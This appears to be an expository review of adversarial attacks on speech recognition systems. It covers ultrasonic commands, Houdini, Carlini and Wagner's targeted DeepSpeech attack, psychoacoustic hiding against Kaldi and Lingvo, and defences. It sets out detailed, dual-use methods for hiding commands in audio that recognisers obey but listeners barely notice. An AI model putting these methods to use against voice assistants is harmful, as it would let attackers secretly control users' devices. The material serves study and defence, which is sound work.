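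Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device with seven recognisers, including Siri and Alexa. The maximum range varied from 2 cm to 1.75 m. Siri is supposed to wake only to its owner's voice, but when they trained it on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others also woke it. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal report 100% success against an Android phone at 3 m and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 m. Later attacks with arrays of ultrasonic speakers reached 7.6 m, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) lists the need for special transducers as a drawback of the method.

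These commands exploit the microphone, and the recogniser correctly transcribes the speech it receives, so they are not adversarial examples. A recogniser robust to every adversarial perturbation would still transcribe them.

### Small changes to real speech

The noise-like commands satisfy Goodfellow's broad 2018 definition of an adversarial example, but they are not small changes to an existing recording. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) excludes them because strange noises may make people suspicious, whereas an adversarial example should sound harmless.

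Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, altered real speech to fool networks that judge who is speaking or how they are speaking. They changed the sound wave directly, because rebuilding speech from MFCCs distorts it even without an attack. In a test with ten listeners, 6% of the responses rated the rebuilt clips as natural, while 100% rated the adversarial examples as natural. Clips with equally strong white noise also scored 100%, so the test does not show that the perturbations were inaudible.

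Each clip was six seconds long, or 96,000 numbers. The target network was recurrent, and its gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 numbers. The gradient for an early frame is, by the chain rule, a product with one factor for each later frame. If every factor were 0.9, the product after 100 frames would be about 0.00003. Gong and Poellabauer therefore trained a surrogate with convolutional layers in place of the recurrent ones, and used it to compute two steps of the fast gradient sign method. The table shows error rates before and after the attack, with ε measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

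| Task | ε | Surrogate | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female speaker | 0.02 | 12%, then 25% | 12%, then 31% |
| Angry or sad speech | 0.015 | 15%, then 42.5% | 16%, then 48% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 29%, then 44% | 31%, then 62% |

The examples transferred so well that they did more damage to the recurrent network than to the surrogate. The two networks had the same early-layer design, which probably helped the transfer.

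Alzantot and colleagues attacked a network that recognises single words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", in one-second clips. They used a genetic algorithm because they believed that gradients could not pass through the MFCC stage, although Carlini and colleagues had already computed such gradients for Sphinx in 2016. The algorithm added random noise to copies of a clip and, for up to 500 rounds, favoured the copies that the network rated most likely to be the target word. The attacker needs the network's probabilities but not its parameters.

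The noise affected only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in each sample, which limited any change to less than 1% of the maximum amplitude. The researchers aimed each of 500 clips at each of the nine other words, and 87% of these 4,500 attempts succeeded. The median time was 37 seconds. In a test, 23 listeners still gave the original word in 89% of their answers and the target in only 0.6%. This was a targeted attack on speech, but with so few possible answers, the task was closer to image classification than to transcription.

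### Houdini and the word error rate

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) attacked a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences. Researchers judge such systems by word error rate, the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number spoken. A slight change to a recording usually leaves this rate the same, so its gradient is almost always zero. The recogniser's training loss changes smoothly, but raising it does not necessarily cause more wrong words.

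Cisse and colleagues combined the two in a new loss:

P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y).

Here y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the recogniser's transcript, g is the recogniser's score for a transcript, ℓ is the word error rate, and γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose half the words in ŷ are wrong. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If ŷ scores 2 higher than y, the probability is about 0.98 and the loss is about 0.49. The word error rate is the same in both cases, but the loss changes with the scores, so it has a usable gradient.

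They tested it on 2,620 recordings of read English. The recogniser's word error rate was 12% before the attack.

| L∞ limit (ε) | Attack with the training loss | Attack with Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

Houdini was clearly better at causing errors, but the exact figures are doubtful. At ε = 0.3, Cisse and colleagues also report that only 12% of characters were wrong. English words average between five and six characters including the space, so even one wrong character in nearly every word would make about 17% of characters wrong, unless many of the errors involved the spaces.

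The perturbations in *Houdini* were faint. Listeners heard an original and an altered recording, then said which of the two a third clip matched. They were right 53.73% of the time, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that people could not tell the recordings apart. But with at least 900 answers, guessing would usually have given a slightly lower score. One reviewer of the paper heard a buzzing sound in the sample files.

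Some examples also transferred to Google Voice when the researchers played them to a phone. It transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The researchers published only a few such cases and gave no success rate.

Targeted attacks were less successful. In one example, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target was "a green thank saint frenzier". The recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which is close but not exact. When the target sounded very different from the original, the attack still made the transcript wrong, but the result was often nothing like the target.

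The same method had much more success with images. It made one network detect a standing person as lying down, and another outline a cartoon minion that was not in the picture. Based on their results, Cisse and colleagues wrote that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech. They did not offer a theory, but a plausible reason is that the attack has to get a whole sequence of letters right.

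Their loss may also have contributed to the problem. Its gradient contains the factor e^(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the two transcripts' scores. This factor falls from 0.14 when d is 2 to about 0.000004 when d is 5. A target that sounds nothing like the recording starts with a very low score, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow. Only months later, Carlini and Wagner made a recogniser output any sentence they chose, so the difficulty probably lay more in the method than in speech itself.

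## Making DeepSpeech transcribe any sentence: Carlini and Wagner, 2018

*Houdini* could only steer a speech recogniser towards sentences that sounded like the original recording. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech transcribe any recording as any sentence they chose, as long as the recording had enough frames to hold the letters. One example on their web page pairs a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" with a slightly altered copy that DeepSpeech transcribes as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

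The attacker in Carlini and Wagner's paper knows all of DeepSpeech's parameters and gives the model the altered recording as a file. An attack counts as a success only if the transcript matches the target letter for letter.

### How DeepSpeech scores a sentence

DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Graves and colleagues introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). CTC makes it possible to train on recordings whose transcripts do not show when each letter occurs. Hannun explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017) that marking the timing of every letter by hand takes too long, and that a rule such as ten frames per letter fails because people speak at different speeds.

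CTC accounts for every possible timing instead. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, and the decoder turns it into text by merging repeats and then deleting the blanks.

The blank lets the network output nothing during a pause, and it also separates double letters. Without a blank between the two l's, an alignment meant as "hello" would reduce to "helo".

Write yᵢ(s) for the probability of symbol s in frame i. The probability of an alignment π is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a text t is the sum over all alignments that reduce to t:

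Pr(t) = Σ_π y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · yₙ(πₙ).

Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network assigns probability 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank. If a dash stands for the blank, the four possible alignments are "aa", "a-", "-a" and "--".

| Alignment | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |
| a– | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| –a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| –– | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (nothing) |

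The text "a" has a probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, so it is the better answer. But a greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives two blanks, and returns nothing. According to Graves's book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, this error is most likely when the network weakly predicts a letter for several frames in a row. A beam-search decoder keeps a shortlist of partial texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each, so here it returns "a". Greedy decoding still works well for many tasks, because trained networks often put most of the probability on a single alignment.

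The training loss is −log Pr(t), where t is the correct transcript. For "a" in the example, it is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Adding up the alignments one by one would be infeasible for real speech, since a text of 50 letters in 100 frames has about 10⁴⁰ of them. CTC instead groups the alignments that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame, so the computation grows only modestly with the length of the recording. In the example, "a" has begun after the first frame with probability 0.4 and has not begun with probability 0.6. An "a" in the second frame completes the text in both cases, which contributes (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.4. A blank completes it only in the first case, which contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is again 0.64.

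This calculation consists of sums and products, so it has a gradient. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust the recording, just as training uses it to adjust the network.

### The first stage of the attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the minimum-norm problem:

minimise dBₓ(δ), on condition that C(x + δ) = t.

Here dBₓ(δ) is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels, and C(x + δ) is DeepSpeech's transcript. Every sample must also stay within the 16-bit range. Szegedy's group had replaced the condition on the image label with a loss, and Carlini and Wagner do the same for the transcript, using the CTC loss for the target sentence.

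The CTC loss reaches zero only when the target has a probability of 1, but the transcript can match the target long before that. In the two-frame example, beam search returns "a" at a loss of 0.45. An optimiser that keeps lowering the loss may therefore keep changing a recording that already produces the target, making the perturbation larger than necessary.

The decibel measure causes a second problem, because it depends only on the loudest sample. Suppose the two largest values in δ are 500 and 499. A penalty on the peak pushes down the first and ignores the second, which the CTC loss may meanwhile push up to 501. The penalty then switches to the second value, the first is free to rise again, and the search goes back and forth without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise the squared L2 norm, which counts every sample, and turn the peak into a hard limit τ:

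minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), on condition that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

Carlini and Wagner start with a large limit, τ. Each time the search finds a perturbation that works, they lower τ and continue from there, stopping when they find no further solution. In their earlier attack on image classifiers, they lowered a similar limit by 10% at a time. The audio attack combines all three ways of posing the problem, because it minimizes a weighted sum within a fixed budget and shrinks the budget to approach the minimum norm.

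To reach the individual samples of the sound wave, the gradient has to pass from the loss back through the recurrent network and then through the preprocessing that turns sound into mel-frequency coefficients. Carlini and Wagner wrote this preprocessing as a series of differentiable steps, so the chain rule applies to it too. Their attack adjusts the whole recording at once, whereas the 2016 attack on Sphinx built its sounds frame by frame. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), because the network is recurrent, the attacker has to account for all time steps together, which makes the optimisation harder.

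Carlini and Wagner ran up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Generating ten at once cut the average to a few minutes per example.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, so its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18% of the peak) to −45 dB (0.6%).

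The paper's abstract describes the altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals but does not explain the figure. It probably refers to power, since 2.8% of the amplitude is about 0.08% of the power. The figure is a poor guide to what a listener would notice, and the paper reports no listening test. A measure based on peaks also ignores timing. A perturbation at 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude could easily be louder than the recording itself during a pause between words.

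### The second stage

Lowering the CTC loss tends to raise the probability of every letter in the target, including those that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech currently outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but lowering the loss also raises the probability of the "A". This uses up part of the perturbation for no benefit.

The second stage replaces the CTC loss with one that ignores finished letters. It needs to know which symbol each frame should produce, and there are too many alignments to try them all. Carlini and Wagner take the recording from the first stage, read off the most probable symbol in each frame, and keep that alignment π fixed. If zᵢ(s) is the network's score for symbol s in frame i, the loss for the frame is

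ℓᵢ = max( [highest zᵢ(s) among symbols s other than πᵢ] − zᵢ(πᵢ), 0 ).

For example, if "D" is the target and scores 3 while "X" scores 5, the loss is 2. The loss falls to 0 once "D" scores as high as "X", and stays there if "D" scores even higher.

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the loss 0 while "D" is behind and positive once it leads, so minimising it would penalise success. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the loss stops falling once the target symbol is ahead. The published workshop version contains the same error, but the corresponding formula in the earlier image paper is in the right order.

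The paper introduces the scores as probabilities but later calls the loss "logit-based". Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In the image paper's tests on handwritten digits with random target classes, attacks that used a margin between logits always found an adversarial example. Attacks that used the same margin between probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept pixels within their range.

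Some letters are harder to produce than others. With a single constant c, the value has to be high enough for the hardest letter, which makes it too high for the rest. The second stage therefore gives each frame its own constant:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓᵢ(x + δ), on condition that dBₓ(δ) < τ.

Started from the first-stage perturbation, this lowered the mean from −31 dB to −38 dB, cutting the peak amplitude by more than half. But the new examples reliably fool only a greedy decoder. Beam search often produced a transcript that was closer to the target than to the original sentence but didn't match the target exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. An attacker who wants DeepSpeech to output nothing might fix the alignment "––". The blank already leads in both frames, so the margin loss is zero and the greedy decoder returns nothing, but beam search still returns "a".

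### Fast text, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner also tried the attack on more extreme tasks. The percentages in the table compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording.

| Task | Mean perturbation | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence, first stage | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to another sentence, second stage (greedy decoder) | −38 dB | 1.3% |
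| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second and outputs at most one character per frame, so it can transcribe at most 50 characters per second. English spoken at 150 words a minute has only about 15. At the maximum rate, the target has only one alignment, with each character in its own frame, so the attacker can use the margin loss from the start. The target can't contain double letters at this rate, because no frame is left for the blank between them.

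The music clips were five seconds long and contained no speech. The attack took 20,000 steps on them, four times its usual maximum. On the web page, DeepSpeech transcribes an altered excerpt from a Bach cello suite as "speech can be embedded in music".

Silencing speech was the easiest task. Carlini and Wagner counted a frame as silent if either the blank or the space had the highest score, which gave the search more freedom than a fixed alignment. They think the ease of silencing speech partly explains why long recordings were easier to alter than short ones. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create letters that were never there. Longer targets were harder, and each extra character added about 0.1 dB of distortion. The two effects roughly cancelled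 out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

### One step or many

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs thousands of steps, whereas the fast gradient sign method fools image classifiers with one. They tried the one-step method on DeepSpeech and found that it could make the transcript wrong, but only with larger perturbations than their own attack needed. It could not make DeepSpeech produce a chosen sentence.

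To see why, they compared two straight lines leading away from the same recording. One followed the sign of the gradient, and the other led to an adversarial example that the full attack had already found. Along each line, they measured the CTC loss for the target sentence. The loss at first fell faster in the gradient direction, but it soon levelled off. In the other direction, it kept falling until it was below 10, which it had to be before DeepSpeech output the target. (A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A sentence that improbable can still be the best candidate because there are so many others.)

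Carlini and Wagner read this as preliminary evidence that audio differs from images. Goodfellow's group had explained adversarial examples by the nearly linear behaviour of networks around each input, but Carlini and Wagner write that "linearity does not hold on the audio domain". They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many rounds of computation in the recurrent network. Abdullah and colleagues also give preprocessing and recurrence as the main reasons attacks on speech differ from attacks on images.

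However, the comparison is not quite fair because the best-known successes of the one-step method on images were untargeted. The method also does badly on the targeted attacks in Carlini and Wagner's image paper. The table shows how often it succeeded there with a step of any size.

| Images | Number of classes | One step, any wrong class | One step, random target | Many steps, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
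| MNIST digits | 10 | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99% | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 99% |

A single step reached a random target about half the time with ten classes, but almost never with 1,000. A recording has far more possible transcripts than that, so a single step would probably fail on DeepSpeech even if sound were no different from pictures.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found the same with five ImageNet networks. Most of their one-step examples missed the target class however large the step. They point out that a one-step attack explores only one line through the space of images, which passes through few classes. For one photograph, they mapped a plane containing the gradient direction of one network. Across that plane, each of the five networks assigned at most 21 of the 1,000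 classes.

A model with perfectly linear scores could fail the same test. Suppose that after a step of size s, the original class scores 5 − s, the target 2s and a third class 1 + 3s. The target overtakes the original class but never catches the third. The loss for the target falls from 5.0 at s = 0 to 2.8 at s = 1, then rises to 3.1 at s = 2, although every score changes at a constant rate. A transcript requires the right symbol to win in every frame at the same step size, so a third symbol has many more chances to outscore the target. The levelling-off that Carlini and Wagner observed is therefore weak evidence about linearity.

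Measuring the scores directly would be a better test. In their image paper, Carlini and Wagner measured the target's score along the line from each original image to its adversarial example, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They report no such measurement for DeepSpeech.

Later experiments suggest that recurrence isn't the main obstacle. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech 2, which has recurrent layers, and a Transformer, a newer design without them. They measured the word error rate against both the words spoken and the attacker's sentence. With changes of up to 1% of the maximum amplitude, a one-step attack raised DeepSpeech 2's error rate against the spoken words from 10.9% to 77.9%, and an attack with seven smaller steps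 raised it to 97.5%. The error rate against the attacker's sentence stayed close to 100% for both recognisers under both attacks. A longer optimisation lowered it to 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% for the Transformer.

Gong and Poellabauer had a different problem, which was that gradients vanish over long recordings. Their network gave one answer for a whole clip. The problem probably matters less for DeepSpeech because it has an output at every frame, so each part of the recording has a short path to at least one output.

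The one-step test shows that an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to keep recomputing the gradient, but not that this need is specific to audio. Even untargeted attacks on images benefit from more steps. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% after one step and more than 99% after many.

### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

Adding a little random noise to a first-stage example removes the target transcript, even when the noise is too weak to affect how DeepSpeech transcribes ordinary speech. Minimum-norm attacks usually have this weakness.

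An attacker can prepare for noise by lowering the average loss over many random noise samples, a technique called expectation over transformation. Carlini and Wagner combined this with higher model confidence in the target transcript, and the resulting adversarial audio still worked with noise added at −30 dB. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, which would raise the first-stage average to around −21 dB, or 9% of the peak.

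MP3 compression is harder to handle because it rounds values and so has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner compressed the recording at each step but computed the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting examples survived compression, but their perturbations were about 15 dB louder, averaging roughly 16% of the recording's peak. The paper gives no success rates for either experiment.

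None of the examples worked when played over the air, because the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the sound. Carlini and Wagner accepted that this made their attack "a limited real-world threat". They expected someone to solve the problem, as researchers had already done for printed pictures, and listed it first among four open questions.

The second question was whether universal perturbations exist for speech, meaning a single sound that, played over any audio, would make a recogniser transcribe the attacker's sentence. The third was whether examples transfer between recognisers, which an attacker without access to the target would need. Żelasko and colleagues later saw little sign of transfer between the two recognisers they studied. The fourth was which defences would carry over from images, since researchers had tested almost all of them only on images.

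Żelasko and colleagues tested two defences that process a recording before it reaches the recogniser. One adds random noise, which exploits the fragility described above. The other uses a vocoder, a neural network that rebuilds the sound wave from a compressed description of the speech and tends to remove the perturbation. The table gives DeepSpeech 2's word error rates on 100 recordings under the longer attack. In the last two rows, the recogniser had also trained on noisy speech.

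| Defence | No attack | Attacked, against the words spoken | Attacked, against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Added noise | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Vocoder and noisy training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, but the attacker knows the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |

Noise mostly kept the attacker's chosen sentence out of the transcript, but it did not recover the original words, and it nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary speech. It protected the Transformer less well, and the transcripts had an error rate of only 24.7% when scored against the attacker's sentence. The vocoder blocked the chosen sentence on both recognisers and recovered many of the original words. When the vocoder was combined with noisy training, the Transformer's error rate was 15.8% on attacked recordings, compared with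 5.2% on unaltered speech.

An attacker who could compute gradients through the vocoder could once again make nearly every transcribed word wrong, but still could not produce the chosen sentence. Żelasko and colleagues count this as a partial success for the defence. However, their attack on DeepSpeech 2 ran for at most 125 steps, while Carlini and Wagner had allowed 5,000, so a longer attack might have succeeded.

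## Perturbations that listeners cannot hear

Carlini and Wagner measured how loud their perturbations were but did not test whether people could hear them. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues made examples with the same attack and asked people whether they heard background noise (*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2019). Listeners reported noise in 66% of the examples, compared with 19% of unaltered recordings. To make the perturbations harder to hear, an attacker has to replace the norm with a model of human hearing.

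### Why a small norm can still be audible

A norm gives every frequency and every moment the same weight, but the ear does not. The threshold in quiet is the level at which a tone becomes audible when there is no other sound. Qin and colleagues approximate it, in decibels, as

3.64 · F^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6(F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · F⁴,

where F is the frequency in kilohertz. This gives about 40 dB at 50 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. A tone at 50 Hz therefore needs nearly 180 times the amplitude of one at 3,300 Hz before anyone can hear it.

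A loud tone hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect known as frequency masking. MP3 encoders use it to decide which parts of a recording to discard. An attacker can put a perturbation at the masked frequencies, where it may be fairly strong without being audible. A much weaker perturbation spread evenly over the recording may be easy to hear wherever the speech doesn't mask it.

For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 volunteers to rate how similar original and altered music clips sounded. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the signal-to-noise ratio, where 1 would mean that the clips would be in the same order by either measure. Some clips differed in pitch or speed, which changes nearly every audio sample value, so the correlation might be higher for added noise alone.

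### Computing a masking threshold

The sounds that do the masking keep changing, so Qin and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each short frame of the recording. A frame has 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and a new one starts every 512 samples. The calculation has four steps:

1. Use a Fourier transform to find the level at each frequency, and scale the levels so that the highest is 96 dB.
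2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands.
3. Work out what each masker hides. A masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale hides sounds at its own frequency up to P − 6.025 − 0.275b. This limit falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies it falls by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark, if P is above 40.
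4. Convert the limits for all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, add them up, and convert the total back. The result is the masking threshold, θ.

For example, a tone of 60 dB at 1,000 Hz is at about 8.5 on the Bark scale and has the following effect.

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 Hz | 2 Bark below | 5 dB | 5 dB |
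| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 4 dB | 25 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | 3 dB | 32 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Bark above | 2 dB | 13 dB |

A perturbation at 1,000 Hz can have more than a third of the tone's amplitude and still be inaudible, but one at 715 Hz must stay below 0.2% of that amplitude.

The attack then needs a penalty for audible sound. If p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, the penalty for a frame is the average over all frequencies of

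max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

In the example, a perturbation of 20 dB at 850 Hz adds nothing to the penalty, while one of 30 dB adds 5 before averaging. Making an inaudible sound even quieter therefore does not reduce the penalty. In practice, Qin and colleagues computed the excess in units of power rather than decibels, because logarithms could make the optimisation unstable.

The threshold depends on an assumed volume. At 96 dB, a masker's effect falls by only 6 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies, compared with about 20 dB per Bark at 60 dB. Few people play speech as loudly as 96 dB, so the formula probably overestimates how well speech hides higher-pitched sounds at ordinary volumes.

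*E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses almost the same penalty defensively, adding perturbations to voice recordings to stop speech synthesisers from imitating the speakers.

### Hidden sentences in Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues introduced masking thresholds to attacks on speech recognisers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser in which a neural network estimates the speech sound in each frame and a separate search finds the most likely words. They knew all of its parameters and gave it the altered recordings as files.

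The attack first looks for the timing of the target sentence that best fits the recording. It then runs gradient descent on the sound wave, using thresholds from an MP3 encoder to scale the gradient at each time and frequency. The perturbation can grow quickly where it is far below the threshold, and the scaled gradient is zero once it has reached the limit. A tolerance, λ, lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels.

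The table shows the results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack. The last column shows how far, on average, the perturbation exceeded the thresholds.

| Tolerance (λ) | Word error rate | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
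| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Choosing the timing well made a large difference. When Schönherr and colleagues instead spread the target evenly over the recording, the word error rate at a tolerance of 20 dB was 64.29%, and the perturbation was more audible.

More steps also helped. With up to 5,000, the attack produced the exact target in 98 of 100 attempts on speech at a tolerance of 40 dB, and in 91 of 100 on music at 0 dB. But even at 0 dB, the perturbation somewhat exceeded the thresholds, partly because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

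The group ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproofed chamber. In the first, 22 people typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the adversarial ones, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. None of them were native English speakers, which may explain the high error rate on the originals.

This test shows that the original speech stayed intelligible, but people can understand speech through audible noise. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) had seven people each transcribe one kind of speech, either clean or altered in one of several ways. The word error rate was 10% for recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 7% for clean speech, although most of Qin's listeners heard noise in examples of this kind.

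The second test measured sound quality. Thirty listeners compared versions of nine clips with the original and rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers later excluded three listeners as unreliable. The versions included an unlabelled copy of the original and an adversarial example made without thresholds. The example without thresholds got the lowest ratings for every clip, so the thresholds helped. But listeners usually rated the original above all the adversarial versions. The main exception was a clip of birdsong, whose masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original.

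The signal-to-noise ratio would have been misleading here. It favoured a tolerance of 20 dB over a tolerance of 0, by 21.8 dB to 19.4 dB, while listeners on average slightly preferred a tolerance of 0. (The difference in their ratings was not statistically significant.)

A recogniser can discard sound that people can't hear, along with any perturbation hidden in it, without losing anything that people use. When Schönherr and colleagues converted their examples to MP3, Kaldi no longer produced the exact target, but it didn't recover the original sentence either. They expected that training on MP3 files would only push attacks into the audible range. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) made this the goal of their defence, *Dompteur*, and a listening test confirmed that attacks on the defended recogniser were audible.

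### Full sentences in Lingvo

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely from neural networks. One network encodes the recording and another generates the transcript from that encoding. Lingvo does not use the CTC loss, so the attack instead lowers the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the target sentence.

Adding the masking penalty from the start did not work well. A perturbation that is still large exceeds the threshold almost everywhere, and the search struggles to reduce it while also changing the transcript. The group therefore split the attack into two stages:

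1. For 1,000 steps, ignore masking and follow the sign of the gradient under an L∞ limit. The limit starts at 2,000, about 6% of the largest possible sample value. The attack checks the transcript every ten steps and tightens the limit by at least a fifth if it matches the target.
2. For 4,000 more steps, drop the limit and minimise the cross-entropy loss plus α times the masking penalty. The weight α starts at 0.05. If a check every 20 steps finds the target transcript, α rises by a fifth. If a check every 50 steps does not, α falls by a fifth.

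The second stage can make the perturbation louder in places, as long as the speech covers it.

Qin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 recordings from audiobooks, each with a different target sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as their target sentences. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error, with a word error rate of 4.47%.

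The group recruited 80 people for the listening study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed simple check questions. Each person did one of three experiments, with 20 tasks, and could replay the recordings. The study used 100 of the new examples, along with examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method for the same targets.

| Answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | New method |
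|---|---|---|---|
| "This recording contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered copy | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| "These two recordings are identical" | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The 85% in the third row is for listeners who heard the same recording twice. The other 15% reported a difference between identical recordings, which is why the study needed this baseline.

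The new method was far better than the old one, but people could still sometimes hear its effects. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, though there may still be a real difference. When listeners had the original for comparison, they picked it out 66% of the time, as they would if they heard the difference in about a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Qin and colleagues call the examples "effectively imperceptible", which is reasonable for someone who hears only the altered recording.

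### Optimising across many rooms

When sound travels from a loudspeaker to a microphone, the microphone also picks up echoes from the walls. A room impulse response describes this effect as the signal the microphone would receive from a single click. Suppose the response is (1, 0, 0.5), meaning that a half-strength echo arrives two samples after the direct sound. The sound (3, −4, 0, 0) then reaches the microphone as (3, −4, 1.5, −2). Even this simple echo changes a finely tuned perturbation, and an attacker rarely knows the room in advance.

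Expectation over transformation addresses this by optimising for many possible rooms at once. Carlini and Wagner had used it against random noise, and Athalye and colleagues had used it to design objects that fool a classifier from many angles. If t(x + δ) is the altered recording after it has passed through room t, the problem is

minimise the average of L(t(x + δ)) over rooms t, on condition that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

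For example, a perturbation with losses of 0.1, 6 and 8 in three rooms works very well in the first, but its average loss is 4.7. The attack minimises the average, so it would select a perturbation with a loss of 1 in every room instead. Computing the average over every room at each step would take too long, so the attack simulates the sound in one randomly chosen room, takes one gradient step and repeats with another room. Over thousands of steps, this tends to produce a perturbation that works in most rooms.

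Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms to make the examples and another 100 to test them. They first found a small perturbation that worked in one random room at a time. They then raised the L∞ limit by 300, about 0.9% of the largest sample value, and kept optimising until the perturbation worked in ten random rooms at once.

To make these robust examples quieter, they added the masking penalty. They calculated it from the original recording, without the simulated room, because a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency. Any part of the perturbation that the speech hides before the echoes are added should therefore mostly stay hidden afterward.

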